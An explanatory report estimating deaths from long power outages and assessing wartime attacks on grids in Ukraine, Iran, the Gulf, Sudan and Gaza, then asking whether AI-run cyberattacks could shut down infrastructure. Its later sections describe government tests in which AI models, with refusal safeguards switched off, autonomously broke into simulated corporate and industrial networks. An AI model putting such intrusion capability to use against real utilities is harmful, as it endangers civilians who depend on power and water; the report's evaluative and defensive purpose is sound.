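Storms kill people directly, so the effect of a power outage during a storm is harder to isolate. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* compares Florida nursing homes that lost power in Hurricane Irma with homes that kept it. Residents of the homes that lost power had 24% higher odds of dying within seven days and 12% higher odds within 30 days. This is some of the best evidence that the outage itself kills people, although the homes that lost power may also have had more storm damage.

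After a hurricane, Puerto Rico's residents went without electricity for an average of 84 days, according to *Energy, Poverty, and Health in Climate Change*. The government at first reported 64 deaths from the storm.

The best-known alternative figure, 4,645 deaths, comes from *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, a household survey by Kishore, Marqués and their co-authors that attributed a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted health care. The Star-Advertiser's *Hurricane Maria death toll in Puerto Rico could exceed 4,000* reports that the estimate is based on 38 deaths in more than 3,000 households, so a few more or fewer would have changed it a lot. The estimate's range is 793 to 8,498.

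Cowan, Zavala and colleagues (2025), in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, used death certificates instead. They counted 18,510 deaths in roughly six months, starting just before the hurricane, which was 1,650 more than in the same months a year earlier. But many people had left the island. At the previous year's death rate, the smaller population would have had about 16,300 deaths, which puts the excess nearer 2,200. The death rate from sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, rose by 43% and the rate from kidney failure by 17%, while cancer deaths did not rise.

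A study for the Puerto Rican government estimated 2,975 deaths, and a later review of all the estimates put the toll at 3,000 to 3,500. Around 3,000 is therefore more credible than either 64 or 4,645. This toll includes people killed by the wind and floods.

### How many children died after the bombing of Iraq's grid?

In early 1991, an American-led coalition bombed Iraq for six weeks and badly damaged its electricity supply, clean water supply and sewage disposal. Later that year, researchers surveyed households across the country. They estimated that deaths of children under five had risen from 43 per 1,000 births before the war to 128 in the first eight months of 1991, which meant 46,900 extra deaths.

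During those eight months there were also two uprisings, and large numbers of people fled. The rise in child mortality was greatest in the Kurdish north. Many of the children might have died even if the power stations had stayed intact. The researchers warned that their data lacked many dates of death and might have missed children who died before the war.

The larger dispute is over deaths in the years that followed, when Iraq was also under UN economic sanctions. A 1999 Unicef survey, conducted in most of the country with Saddam Hussein's government, found that child mortality had roughly doubled in 1991 and stayed high. Unicef's director said 500,000 fewer children would have died if child mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* cites one estimate of 380,000 to 480,000 deaths for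 1991–98 and another of no more than 68,000 for 1991–96.

*Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) compares the 1999 results with three surveys from 2004, 2006 and 2011, after Saddam fell. All three show only a slight rise in child mortality in 1991 and a rate of around 40 per 1,000 in the late 1990s. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that the Iraqi government, which supplied the interviewers and wanted the sanctions lifted, had rigged the 1999 data.

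Their case is strong. Mothers sometimes leave out children who died. The organisers of the 2004 survey suspected this and sent interviewers back to every household, but the child death rate was still low. When researchers revisited women in Baghdad who had reported child deaths in a smaller 1995 survey, they could not confirm many of the deaths.

However, even a slight rise can mean many deaths. Iraq had more than 600,000 births a year, so an increase of 5 per 1,000 would mean at least 3,000 more child deaths a year. None of these surveys separates children who died because the pumps stopped from those who died of hunger or in the fighting, so the death toll from bombing the grid is unknown. No good evidence supports the claim that it was in the hundreds of thousands.

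Dyson and Cetorelli think Iraq's food rationing probably limited the harm. If so, many children who had lost water and power survived because the state could still hand out food.

### What makes a wartime outage different?

The blackouts in New York and Spain ended quickly because engineers had little to rebuild. In New York, the grid's protective systems switched lines off before they were damaged. But a missile destroys equipment, and some large custom-built grid equipment takes 12 to 24 months to make (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023, *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*).

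An attacker can also strike again after the repair, as Russia has done in Ukraine, or kill the repair crews. McAvoy and colleagues describe "double-tap" strikes, in which a second attack hits those who come to help after the first. The attacker can choose the coldest week of winter and hit fuel depots and roads along with the power stations, so that the backups fail too.

Puerto Rico had options that a besieged city would not have. Some dialysis centres brought in generators and water filters from the mainland, and many residents left.

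These differences mostly make the outage longer, which fits Geairon's argument that lasting disruption does more harm than the initial strike. AI could also have its greatest effect here. If software detects a repaired substation in satellite images a week sooner than analysts would have, an attacker with missiles to spare can cut the power again a week sooner.

On the other hand, people in a long war prepare by buying generators, digging wells and learning which clinics still have power, so later blackouts may kill fewer people per day than the first. Death rates from peacetime blackouts are therefore an unreliable guide to war, but a siege or repeated strikes would probably cause much higher rates.

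### Would a year without power kill most of a country?

Claims that a long blackout would kill most of a country's people usually concern an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground that can damage electronics across a continent. Speakers have also made such claims about other causes of long blackouts. Pry (2014), who had worked for the official American commission on such attacks, told Congress that a natural or nuclear pulse could kill "9 of 10 Americans" through starvation, disease and the collapse of society.

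At a July 2008 hearing, recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009), Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described the then-unpublished novel *One Second After*, in which 90% of Americans are dead a year after an EMP attack. He asked William Graham, the chairman of the EMP commission, whether this was realistic. Graham replied, "We think that is in the correct range." He said the country had no experience of such a loss, but reasoned that a basically rural economy could probably support about 30 million people, a tenth of the population.

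Later versions of the claim sounded more like the result of a study. Power Magazine's *Expert* reports that in 2015 James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told the Senate that there were two estimates of how many people would die, two-thirds and 90%, and that the commission's 2008 report dealt with the matter briefly. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* quotes a looser figure from another commissioner, Wood, who said the commission's estimate was "tens of millions, perhaps a great deal more", though he added that most Americans would die.

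The measured blackouts give a rough point of comparison. The table divides excess deaths by the number of person-days without power.

| Outage | People affected | Days without power | Excess deaths | Deaths per million person-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2003 | 8 million | 1.2 | 90 | 9 |
| Mainland Spain, 2025 | 45 million | 0.4 | 167 | 9 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | 3.3 million | 84 | 2,975 | 11 |

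The close agreement is partly luck, since all three death tolls are uncertain and Puerto Rico's toll includes storm deaths. At ten deaths per million person-days, a year without power for 300 million Americans would cause about 1.1 million deaths. The rate would have to be about 250 times as high for 270 million to die.

The figure would certainly be higher than ten, because none of these places ran out of food. At the hearing, Graham agreed that an average city has about three days' supply of food. The argument for an enormous death toll depends mainly on what happens after those three days.

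Researchers at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, have modelled how a long blackout would affect the food supply. In *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024) linked the power grid to fuel, the internet, transport and the workforce, and checked their model against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts. In their model, if a cyberattack shut down the American grid for weeks or months, people would eat much less, but there would probably still be enough calories for everyone if food were shared equally. A year-long recovery from an electromagnetic pulse could cause famine.

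Farms would still produce food, but less of it. Moersdorf and colleagues, several of them also at ALLFED, estimated that if the whole world lost its electricity and industry, yields of the main crops would fall by 15–37% in the first year, while farmers rationed their remaining fuel and fertiliser. Once those ran out, the fall would reach 35–48%. Some regions could lose up to 75%. The model excludes the loss of improved crop varieties, so the true fall could be larger. But people could eat much of the maize and soya that farmers now feed to animals.

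This undermines Graham's assumption that the number of survivors would equal the population a rural economy could support. Cole (2016), in *Feeding everyone if industry is disabled*, concluded that farming and other methods that need no industry could feed everyone on Earth several times over. Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016), in *Non food needs if industry is disabled*, found that nearly everyone could also have water, shelter and basic health care.

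These results show what is physically possible with planning and cooperation, but a country at war might have neither. Denkenberger and colleagues say the world has only a few months of stored food, and that people would struggle to move it without industry. Grain stored in Iowa can't feed someone in New York if the trucks have no fuel. A year-long blackout across a whole country could therefore plausibly kill millions of people, perhaps tens of millions, but nobody has shown that it would kill most of the population.

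The death toll would depend heavily on whether the government could still bring food and people together. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest moving city residents to farming areas, where they could help with the harvest, and building a backup radio network to tell them where to go.

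## What have drones and missiles done to power grids and cities in recent wars?

Russian attacks left Ukraine able to supply only about 60% of the electricity it needed in January 2026. American and Israeli bombing badly damaged about 7% of Iran's generating capacity, and Gaza has lost about half of its buildings. AI probably caused only a small part of the damage to power grids, because power stations don't move and attackers can find them on a map. No public record shows how small that part was.

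Governments at war supply most of the damage figures. They may exaggerate the damage to win aid or understate it to keep the enemy uncertain about what its strikes achieved.

### Five winters of attacks on Ukraine's grid

*The War on the Grid* (Global Rift, 2026) dates the start of Russia's campaign against Ukraine's power grid to 10 October 2022, when Russia fired a wave of missiles at Ukrainian cities. In the first winter, Russia mainly attacked the high-voltage substations that link the national grid. In 2024 it turned to power stations. UN human rights monitors counted nine waves of attacks between March and August of that year and reported that Russia had destroyed about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, half of what Ukraine needs in winter. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.) Some cities had no power for 12 hours or more a day, even in summer.

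Engineers repaired part of the damage. Ukraine's energy ministry expected to have 17.6 gigawatts available for the winter of 2025–26, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). Then the attacks intensified. President Zelensky said that demand reached 18 gigawatts on 15 January 2026 and the system could provide only 11, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's power demand hits 18 GW*. Many people in Kyiv had no heating or electricity in temperatures of −25°C.

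Ukraine's Ministry of Energy (2026) reported that the winter's attacks had damaged more than 9 gigawatts of generating capacity by early March. Crews had partly restored 3.5 gigawatts, and new small generators had added 0.9. If capacity before the winter campaign was 17.6 gigawatts, that left about 13. In August the energy minister put capacity at 12 gigawatts, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia will try and destroy the rest of Ukraine's power generation capacity*. That figure is plausible after a summer of further strikes, but the same article puts capacity before the winter campaign at 14 gigawatts rather than 17.6. Outsiders can't resolve the difference because Ukraine keeps detailed energy data secret under martial law.

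The attacks grew heavier again in autumn 2026. Ukraine's energy ministry counted around 200 hits on power facilities in the week of 5–11 October (Culverwell, 2026, *Russia turns to new tactics to destroy Ukraine’s energy grid this winter*). Zelensky said Russia struck 26 energy sites on the night of 13 October and left at least 600,000 people without power. Kyiv's metro briefly lost power.

On 3 November, Russia launched 289 drones, 17 ballistic missiles and 59 cruise missiles, according to the energy minister's figures quoted in *Russia hits substation critical for nuclear power plant in biggest mass attack* (Culverwell, 2026). The attack hit ten regions and stopped three power stations belonging to DTEK, the largest private energy company. Three of the drones flew at a substation that the Khmelnytskyi nuclear plant needs for stable operation. *One of largest Russian attacks yet on Ukraine’s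 energy system* (Mukhina, 2026) reported that the attack also cut off water in Kyiv.

By 21 November the energy ministry had counted more than 1,000 strikes since September, or about 12 a day, according to ABC News' *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026). Ukrinform's *Лише за три дні зими РФ завдала понад 40 ударів по енергетиці* (2026) reports more than 40 in the first three days of December. Zelensky counted 256 between the start of the previous heating season and mid-January, though he may have counted differently. On 4 December, most regions had power cuts at all hours.

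UNDP's *Updated Ukraine Recovery and Reconstruction Needs Assessment Released* (2026) summarises the latest damage assessment by the World Bank, the UN, the European Commission and Ukraine's government. The assessment runs only to the end of 2025, so it leaves out the worst of last winter and all of this autumn. Direct damage had reached $195 billion by then, up from $176 billion a year earlier. The number of damaged or destroyed energy assets had risen by about 21%, and 14% of all housing was damaged or destroyed. Rebuilding would cost almost $588 billion over ten years, nearly three times Ukraine's annual output. This is far more than the direct damage, partly because it includes modernisation. Energy accounts for $90.6 billion of the total, of which Ukraine's Ministry of Energy says $71 billion would go to power generation.

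### The race between damage and repair

A single strike on a grid does limited harm if crews can repair the damage and the attacker doesn't return. Suppose a grid has 18 gigawatts of working capacity. Each week, attacks knock out 1 gigawatt and crews repair 0.6, a net loss of 0.4. After ten weeks, 14 gigawatts are left. If the attacks had stopped after the first week, crews would have finished the repairs in less than two more weeks.

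If demand is 16 gigawatts, residents notice nothing for the first five weeks, because the grid started with 2 gigawatts to spare. By the tenth week it is 2 gigawatts short. Sharing that shortage equally would leave each household without power for three hours a day.

Slower repairs do as much harm as heavier attacks. If repair crews restore only 0.4 gigawatts a week, the grid ends up with 12 gigawatts and the daily power cut doubles to six hours. Without slowing repairs, an attacker would have to knock out 1.2 gigawatts a week to get the same result.

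Russia seems to be both damaging Ukraine's power grid and slowing its repair. *Fix it, get hit again* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the energy minister accused Russia of targeting repair crews. Crews also lose time during air-raid alerts, which sounded almost continuously in Kyiv in September. *Russia is trying to break Ukraine's power grid before winter* (Mukhina, 2026) describes repeat strikes that damage equipment before crews have finished repairing it.

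According to the ministry's figures for last winter, Russia damaged an average of 0.4 gigawatts of capacity a week over about 22 weeks, and crews restored 0.16. As a rough comparison, crews restored about two fifths of what was damaged, compared with three fifths in the example. Real rates also change from week to week, because crews fix the easiest things first and then run short of large transformers, while the attacker may run short of missiles.

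### How much of the damage in Ukraine did AI cause?

Most of the damage would probably have happened without AI. Missiles and simple drones were enough to destroy 9 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024. Russia's main attack drone is the Geran, its version of the Iranian Shahed. Luftlage's *Networking the Shahed* explains that these drones traditionally fly to a pre-programmed point by inertial and satellite navigation, which needs no AI. They are cheap enough to launch in huge numbers. *Analysis Of Shahed Drones From Ukraine To The Middle East* reports that Russia was launching an average of 140 a day by February 2025 and describes how it used them to exhaust Ukraine's supply of interceptors.

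Some newer drones carry AI. The Observation Post describes the Geran-2 MS, which has an infrared camera and a processor that can classify targets at the end of the flight. OECD's *Russian Military Deploys AI-Enabled Shahed Drones for Autonomous Attacks in Ukraine* (2026) describes the Geran Seeker, which can complete an attack after its operator loses contact. Ukraine's air force says Russia also uses AI to plan drone routes, according to the Ukrainian news site DSnews.

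AI could help a drone recognise a substation's transformer and hit it instead of the gravel beside it. It could also plan better routes, taking more drones around air defences. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that some Gerans compare the ground below with stored pictures, which makes jamming their satellite signal less effective. Software can do this matching with or without AI.

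AI could make a greater difference against moving targets, such as a repair truck or a coal train, than against fixed ones. Russia has object-recognition software that could be used this way. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators recovered readable object-recognition code from the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. No published evidence shows that Russia has used AI to hunt repair crews.

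Several other changes could explain why the attacks have become more damaging:

- **Jet engines.** Ukraine's small mobile air-defence units shoot down 95–99% of ordinary Shaheds but no more than 40–60% of the jet-powered ones, according to Popova (2026), in *The winter war*. Out of 100 drones, these units would miss between 1 and 5 ordinary ones but at least 40 with jet engines.
- **Human pilots.** Defence24 reports that Russian operators steered Gerans by live video over Starlink satellites until the system's blocking in February 2026, and then went back to mobile phone networks.
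- **Ballistic missiles.** The substations that supply Kyiv have protection against drones but not against ballistic missiles, which are much harder to shoot down.

Humans made the decision to attack Ukraine's grid. RFE/RL's *A Russian Blueprint For A Cold, Dark Winter In Ukraine* describes a document that sets out a campaign to cut civilians' power, heat and water. The International Criminal Court has issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian commanders and officials over the first winter's strikes.

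Even if AI causes only a small share of the damage, it could account for a large share of the resulting power shortage. Suppose that in the earlier example AI accounts for 0.1 of the 1.0 gigawatts lost each week. Without it, the grid would have 15 gigawatts after ten weeks instead of 14, and the shortage would be 1 gigawatt instead of 2. AI would have caused a tenth of the damage but half of the final shortage. Nobody has published an estimate of the real share. To make one, researchers would need to know which weapon disabled each piece of equipment and whether AI had guided that weapon.

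### Iran and the Gulf

Iran's deputy energy minister, Mostafa Rajabi Mashhadi, said that the bombing between 28 February and 8 April 2026 badly damaged more than 7,000 of the country's roughly 100,000 megawatts of generating capacity. Crews had restored more than 2,500 megawatts by 7 June, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *İran'da, ABD-İsrail saldırılarında elektrik santrallerinin*. Rajabi Mashhadi's figures exclude any damage from American attacks after the ceasefire, and they are hard to check against satellite images because he did not say where the damaged plants were.

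On these figures, the bombing knocked out about 1.2 gigawatts a week. If the crews did all their repairs after the ceasefire, they restored about 0.3 gigawatts a week, a quarter of the rate at which the bombing had knocked it out. At that pace, restoring the remaining 4.5 gigawatts would have taken until late September, and probably longer if the crews had left the hardest repairs for last.

Iran lost almost as many gigawatts as Ukraine did last winter. Its grid is much larger, but the country already had frequent power cuts in summer, when people run their air conditioners, so it had little spare capacity to absorb the loss. An Iranian vice-president warned in May that the war damage could make the cuts worse.

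The bombing of Iran hit steel mills, petrochemical plants, ports and transport routes as well as the electricity supply. One estimate puts the total damage at $270 billion, nearly three quarters of the country's annual output (Hussain, 2026, *Iran survived 3 months of war. Can it survive the aftermath?*).

AI's part in this is unknown. Maven may have helped American planners strike more sites in 40 days than they could have otherwise, but American and Israeli forces could have found and bombed the power stations without AI. The Pentagon has not disclosed whether Maven generated any of those targets.

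Iran retaliated against Arab Gulf states mainly with drones, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf*. By 27 March, the United Arab Emirates had counted about 1,835 drones and 393 missiles. Iranian weapons hit ports, airports, oil facilities and data centres, and an aluminium plant in Abu Dhabi needed up to a year of repairs.

Water is a major weakness for the Gulf states, which get most of their drinking water from desalination plants on the coast. On 7 March, Iran accused the United States of attacking a desalination plant on Iran's Qeshm Island and cutting off water to 30 villages. The United States and Israel both denied it. The next day, an Iranian drone damaged a desalination plant in Bahrain. Neither side went on to destroy the other's water supply.

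Gulf governments have not published a total for lost power or water capacity. The known damage was light for the number of weapons Iran fired, mostly because air defences stopped so many of them. But the interceptor missiles were running out. One American research institute estimated that the Emirates and Kuwait had used about three quarters of their Patriot interceptors by the end of March.

There is no public evidence that AI played a role in Iran's attacks on these plants. Some of the damage did not come from aimed strikes. Kuwait's electricity ministry said falling drone debris started the fuel tank fire at the Subiya power station.

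### Sudan and Gaza

There is no reliable total for the generating capacity Sudan has lost in the war between the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF). In January 2025, drones hit the power station at the Merowe dam, one of the country's main sources of electricity, and caused blackouts across several states. In May, drones struck three power stations in Omdurman, across the Nile from Khartoum. The water-treatment works lost power, and many people turned to unsafe water. UNICEF reported that cholera cases in Khartoum state rose from 90 to 815 a day between 15 and 25 May.

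The cholera cases that followed the blackout are one of the clearest wartime examples of a reverberating effect, but the blackout can't account for all of them. Cholera was already spreading before the strikes, and people were returning to neighbourhoods with ruined pipes and clinics.

Hospitals have also suffered direct attacks. The World Health Organization (WHO) reported that 70 people died in a strike on the Saudi hospital in El Fasher in January 2025. Local officials blamed an RSF drone. That October, after the RSF captured the city, the WHO cited reports that gunmen had killed more than 460 patients and companions at the same hospital. No public evidence links AI to any of these attacks.

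In Gaza, the best damage figures come from the UN's satellite centre, UNOSAT, which compares images taken before and during the war. Using images from 11 October 2025, just after a ceasefire began, it found damage to about 198,000 structures, or 81% of the total, including about 123,000 that were destroyed. This count does not rely on the warring parties' claims, but images taken from above can miss damage to walls and interiors.

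The images also don't show how each building was destroyed. Israel's Gospel program probably added targets to the list for air strikes, but Israeli troops also demolished whole streets with explosives and bulldozers after taking control of them. The share of the 123,000 attributable to AI is therefore unknown.

Gaza lost its electricity mainly through a political decision that required no AI and hardly any weapons. Israel cut off the supply lines after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and then blocked fuel deliveries. Gaza's only power station shut down within days.

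### Why hasn't Ukraine's grid collapsed?

Ukraine's grid has come close to collapse, but it still supplies every government-controlled region with power for at least part of the day. When demand exceeds supply, a grid becomes unstable, and power stations can disconnect one after another to avoid damage, which could black out the whole country. The operator prevents this by switching districts off in turn, leaving residents without power for hours.

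Repair crews in Ukraine have kept working under fire, with substantial foreign help. By February 2026, partners had sent 27,000 tonnes of energy equipment, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Energy. Air defences stop most of the slower drones. RBC-Ukraine reports that some interceptor drones have AI software that helps the operator lock on to a Shahed drone.

Imports from the European Union cover part of Ukraine's electricity shortfall. In January, Ukraine's connections could carry about 2.3 gigawatts, a third of the 7 gigawatts it lacked. But high prices meant it often imported only a fraction of that capacity, as The Star's *Ukraine able to meet only 60% of electricity need after Russian attacks* (2026) reports. Green Deal Ukraina adds that bottlenecks within the grid can keep imported power from reaching the centre and east, where it is often needed most.

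Small local generators are harder to destroy than a large power station. Kyiv planned to start 9 megawatts of new generation on one day in February. If the 900 megawatts that Ukraine added last winter came in 9-megawatt units, Russia would have to hit 100 of them to remove as much power as it could by disabling one big plant. DTEK has also opened six battery sites that can together supply 600,000 homes for two hours, enough to cover part of the evening peak.

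Two less-discussed factors have also limited Ukraine's power shortages. Ukraine inherited far more power stations from the Soviet era than it needed, so it could lose many of them before shortages began. Russia has also largely refrained from striking the nuclear plants, which produce more than half of the country's electricity. An energy official told Culverwell in October that drones were flying near these plants and that Russia might be preparing to attack them.

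Ukraine's experience shows that a large country can keep a damaged grid running for years if it has skilled crews, friendly neighbours and a functioning government. Many countries lack at least one of these. Taiwan has no power lines to a neighbour. A Gulf city that lost its desalination plants would run out of drinking water long before engineers could rebuild them, even if its grid kept working. In Sudan, a few drones cut off power and water to much of the capital region.

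Ukraine may not get through this winter as it did the last. In August it had about 12 gigawatts of capacity, against peak winter demand of about 17, and Russia has struck the energy system more than 1,000 times since then. Culverwell reports that Kyiv has not prepared enough backup generation, and many residents have left the city.

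## Could AI-run cyberattacks shut down a country's infrastructure?

AI-run cyberattacks could probably cut off power or water in parts of a country for hours or days, but nobody has shown that they could keep a whole country's services down for weeks, as bombing can. The best-known wartime blackouts caused by hackers, in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, didn't involve modern AI, and engineers restored the power within about six hours. Since then, AI has made breaking into computer networks much cheaper. In a British government test published in December 2026, an AI model broke into a well-protected simulated company for a typical cost of $168. But breaking into a power company's office network doesn't necessarily let an attacker cut off the power.

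### Why is a power grid harder to hack than an office?

Most offices run the same few operating systems and programs, so a method that works against one company often works against the next. Once inside, attackers can lock or delete files, which may be all the damage they want to do.

The computers that control physical equipment in power stations and waterworks vary widely. Two substations may have controllers from different makers, installed 20 years apart, with settings that engineers chose for each site. An intruder has to work out what each device does and what would happen if its settings changed, and it is hard to rehearse an attack without owning the same equipment. Grid operators plan for the sudden loss of any single large power station or line, so switching one off may not cause a blackout. Separate protective devices can also stop a machine before it breaks.

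Long blackouts are harder to cause than short ones. If a hacker opens a switch, a technician can drive to the substation and close it. To keep the power off for months, hackers would have to destroy equipment that takes months to replace. Software can in principle destroy equipment. Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009–10. But its makers designed it for one plant and reportedly tested it on centrifuges of the same type.

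### What does AI change?

AI can do much of the slow work in a cyberattack, such as reading unfamiliar code and trying one approach after another. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures their progress by how long the hacking tasks they can complete alone would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that this time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a rate of almost sixfold a year. Two models that AISI tested after that estimate exceeded the trend.

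The number of targets may matter more than the skill of each attack. Suppose that hackers who try to cut off a utility's power succeed 5% of the time. A team that can work on 10 utilities a year should expect one success every two years. If AI lets the team work on 200 at once, the team should expect 10 successes, even though its chance at each utility is still 5%.

To black out a whole country, attackers would also have to strike many places at about the same time, because defenders everywhere start looking for intruders after the first attack. If attackers are hiding in ten networks, and each network's defenders have a 10% chance of noticing them before the attack, there is a 65% chance that at least one group of defenders will notice and can warn the others. Attackers could improve their odds by working faster. The hackers behind Ukraine's 2015 blackout spent at least six months inside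 the power companies' networks, and defenders would have much less time to catch an attacker who needed only a few days.

### The test of December 2026

AISI builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and tells a model to take them over. The hardest so far is Zero Energy. Despite its name, it simulates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research, not a power grid. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the designers deliberately left a way in for models to find in an earlier range but not in Zero Energy.

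OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, but it may not always succeed, since a model with a 78% chance of success per attempt would do the same about one time in 20. An attacker doesn't need every attempt to work, however. At $168 each, attempts on 1,000 similar networks would cost $168,000, less than a tenth of the price of a Tomahawk missile.

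Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several test conditions that helped the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. The network had automated defences, but no security team was watching it. A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, as if they had already gained a foothold, though they had no passwords. However, the models had no internet access, and AISI thinks they are probably capable of more than the test showed.

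The setup mistake is itself a reason for concern, because specialists made it despite spending five months designing, building and securing the network. A small water company with one IT technician has probably made worse mistakes. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the newest models could, and probably would, break into some British organisations' networks (陈, 2026, *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题”，英国提醒企业：赶紧查漏洞！*).

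However, the test is weak evidence that AI could shut down a live power grid. Zero Energy had no turbines or substations to control, and no control-room staff to respond when a screen went blank. A model could set off alarms and still pass, as long as the automated defences didn't stop it. The test also ended once the model had taken over the network. Someone attacking a grid would then have to find a way to the control equipment, understand it and cause a blackout that engineers couldn't quickly reverse.

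An older AISI range, Cooling Tower, which The Decoder describes as a simulation of an industrial control system, comes closer to this problem. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure doesn't show what it could do in the industrial part. A later version of the model completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. This is the best public evidence that AI can carry an attack from office computers to industrial controls. But the simulated network was small and undefended, and the model started inside it.

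Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in the top tier, "Elite".

### What have hackers done to infrastructure in wartime?

On 23 December 2015, hackers took over the control computers of three Ukrainian power companies and switched off substations. About 225,000 customers lost power for between one and six hours. Staff drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand. A year later, hackers used a program that could send commands to grid equipment automatically to disable a substation near Kyiv, cutting off about a fifth of the city's electricity for roughly an hour. Automated attacks on power grids are therefore older than today's AI. Western governments blame both attacks on Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence.

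Hackers attacked Poland, which supports Ukraine but is not at war, on 29 December 2025. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the targets included more than 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The hackers got in through vulnerable internet-connected devices, wiped data and damaged controllers. Grid companies could no longer monitor or control the wind and solar farms remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity and the heating stayed on. In August, CERT Polska (2026), the country's cyber response team, revealed that the hackers had also attacked a second heat and power plant in December.

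CERT Polska blames a group linked to the FSB, Russia's security service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos had pointed to Sandworm. Investigators also suspected that a language model had written part of one of the data-wiping programs. If so, AI saved the hackers some programming, but they got in because security was weak.

In the Iran war, cyber operations mainly supported the bombing. General Caine said American cyber and space operations disrupted Iranian communications and sensors before the first strikes. Israel had reportedly hacked Tehran's traffic cameras and used them to track senior leaders, including Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, whom it killed on the first day. Hackers also used a popular prayer app to urge soldiers to lay down their arms.

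An hour-long disruption can be very useful to an air force if its planes arrive during that hour, but it does little lasting harm to a city. In Iran, the largest effect on civilians was the loss of internet access, with connections falling to 1–4% of normal for more than 60 hours. Monitoring groups attributed this to both cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, but Iran's government has also cut off the internet in earlier crises, so it is unknown how much of the outage hackers caused.

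Iran's own hackers have achieved less against infrastructure. In late July, a cyberattack hit about 36 municipal water systems in Minnesota, and American officials suspect Iran. Four of the cities confirmed they were affected but said their drinking water was fine. Iran's drones did far more harm to computing, damaging two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain and knocking out online services across the region.

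| Attack | Method | Immediate effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Cyber | 225,000 customers lost power | 1–6 hours |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | Cyber | A fifth of the city's power lost | About 1 hour |
| Poland, December 2025 | Cyber | Remote control lost at more than 30 sites | No blackout |
| Ukraine, winter 2025–26 | Bombing | Over 9 gigawatts damaged | Less than half restored by early March |
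| Iran, February–April 2026 | Bombing | 7 gigawatts badly damaged | About a third restored by June |

In mid-January 2026, Ukraine was 7 gigawatts short of the 18 it needed. Shared equally, that shortage would have left every household without power for more than nine hours a day. The shortage affected the whole country, and one day of it was worse than the longest outage in 2015.

The record of past cyberattacks may understate what hackers could do. Russia had missiles, which more reliably keep a power station out of action. The internet blackout in Iran hampered Iranian hackers in the first days of the war. States may also be saving their best access to other countries' grids for a larger war, because using it would reveal it. Even so, no known cyberattack has cut power for anything close to the weeks or months that Blouin and colleagues assumed when they modelled the American food supply.

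Cyberattacks and bombing can also reinforce each other. Russian hackers caused a power cut in Ukraine on 10 October 2022, the day of the first large missile attack on the grid. Operators who lose their control screens during a missile attack may be unable to isolate damaged lines in time, and a local failure could spread. AI would be most dangerous in such combined attacks, because it could attack many control rooms during the same raid.

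### How can defenders respond?

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own systems. AISI staff spent two weeks using AI to look for mistakes in a copy of AISI's research platform and found one that let attackers impersonate other users. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said the team behind Linux, which runs much of the world's computing, had fixed more than 1,000 flaws in a single month (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

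Infrastructure benefits from software patches more slowly than offices do. A power company may have to shut down a plant before it can safely update the controllers. If it updates them once a year, a newly discovered flaw stays open for six months on average, even if the manufacturer writes a patch immediately. Some old controllers no longer get patches at all.

Checking software mathematically could remove whole classes of flaws. Engineers state exactly what a program must never do, such as write to memory outside its own area, and a computer checks a proof that it never will. In an American military research project in the 2010s, hackers who already had access to part of a helicopter's computer could not break through checked software to reach the flight controls. Such proofs used to take experts years, but AI can now write many of them. The proofs don't stop an attacker who has a stolen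 password, and they cover only the properties that the engineers thought to state.

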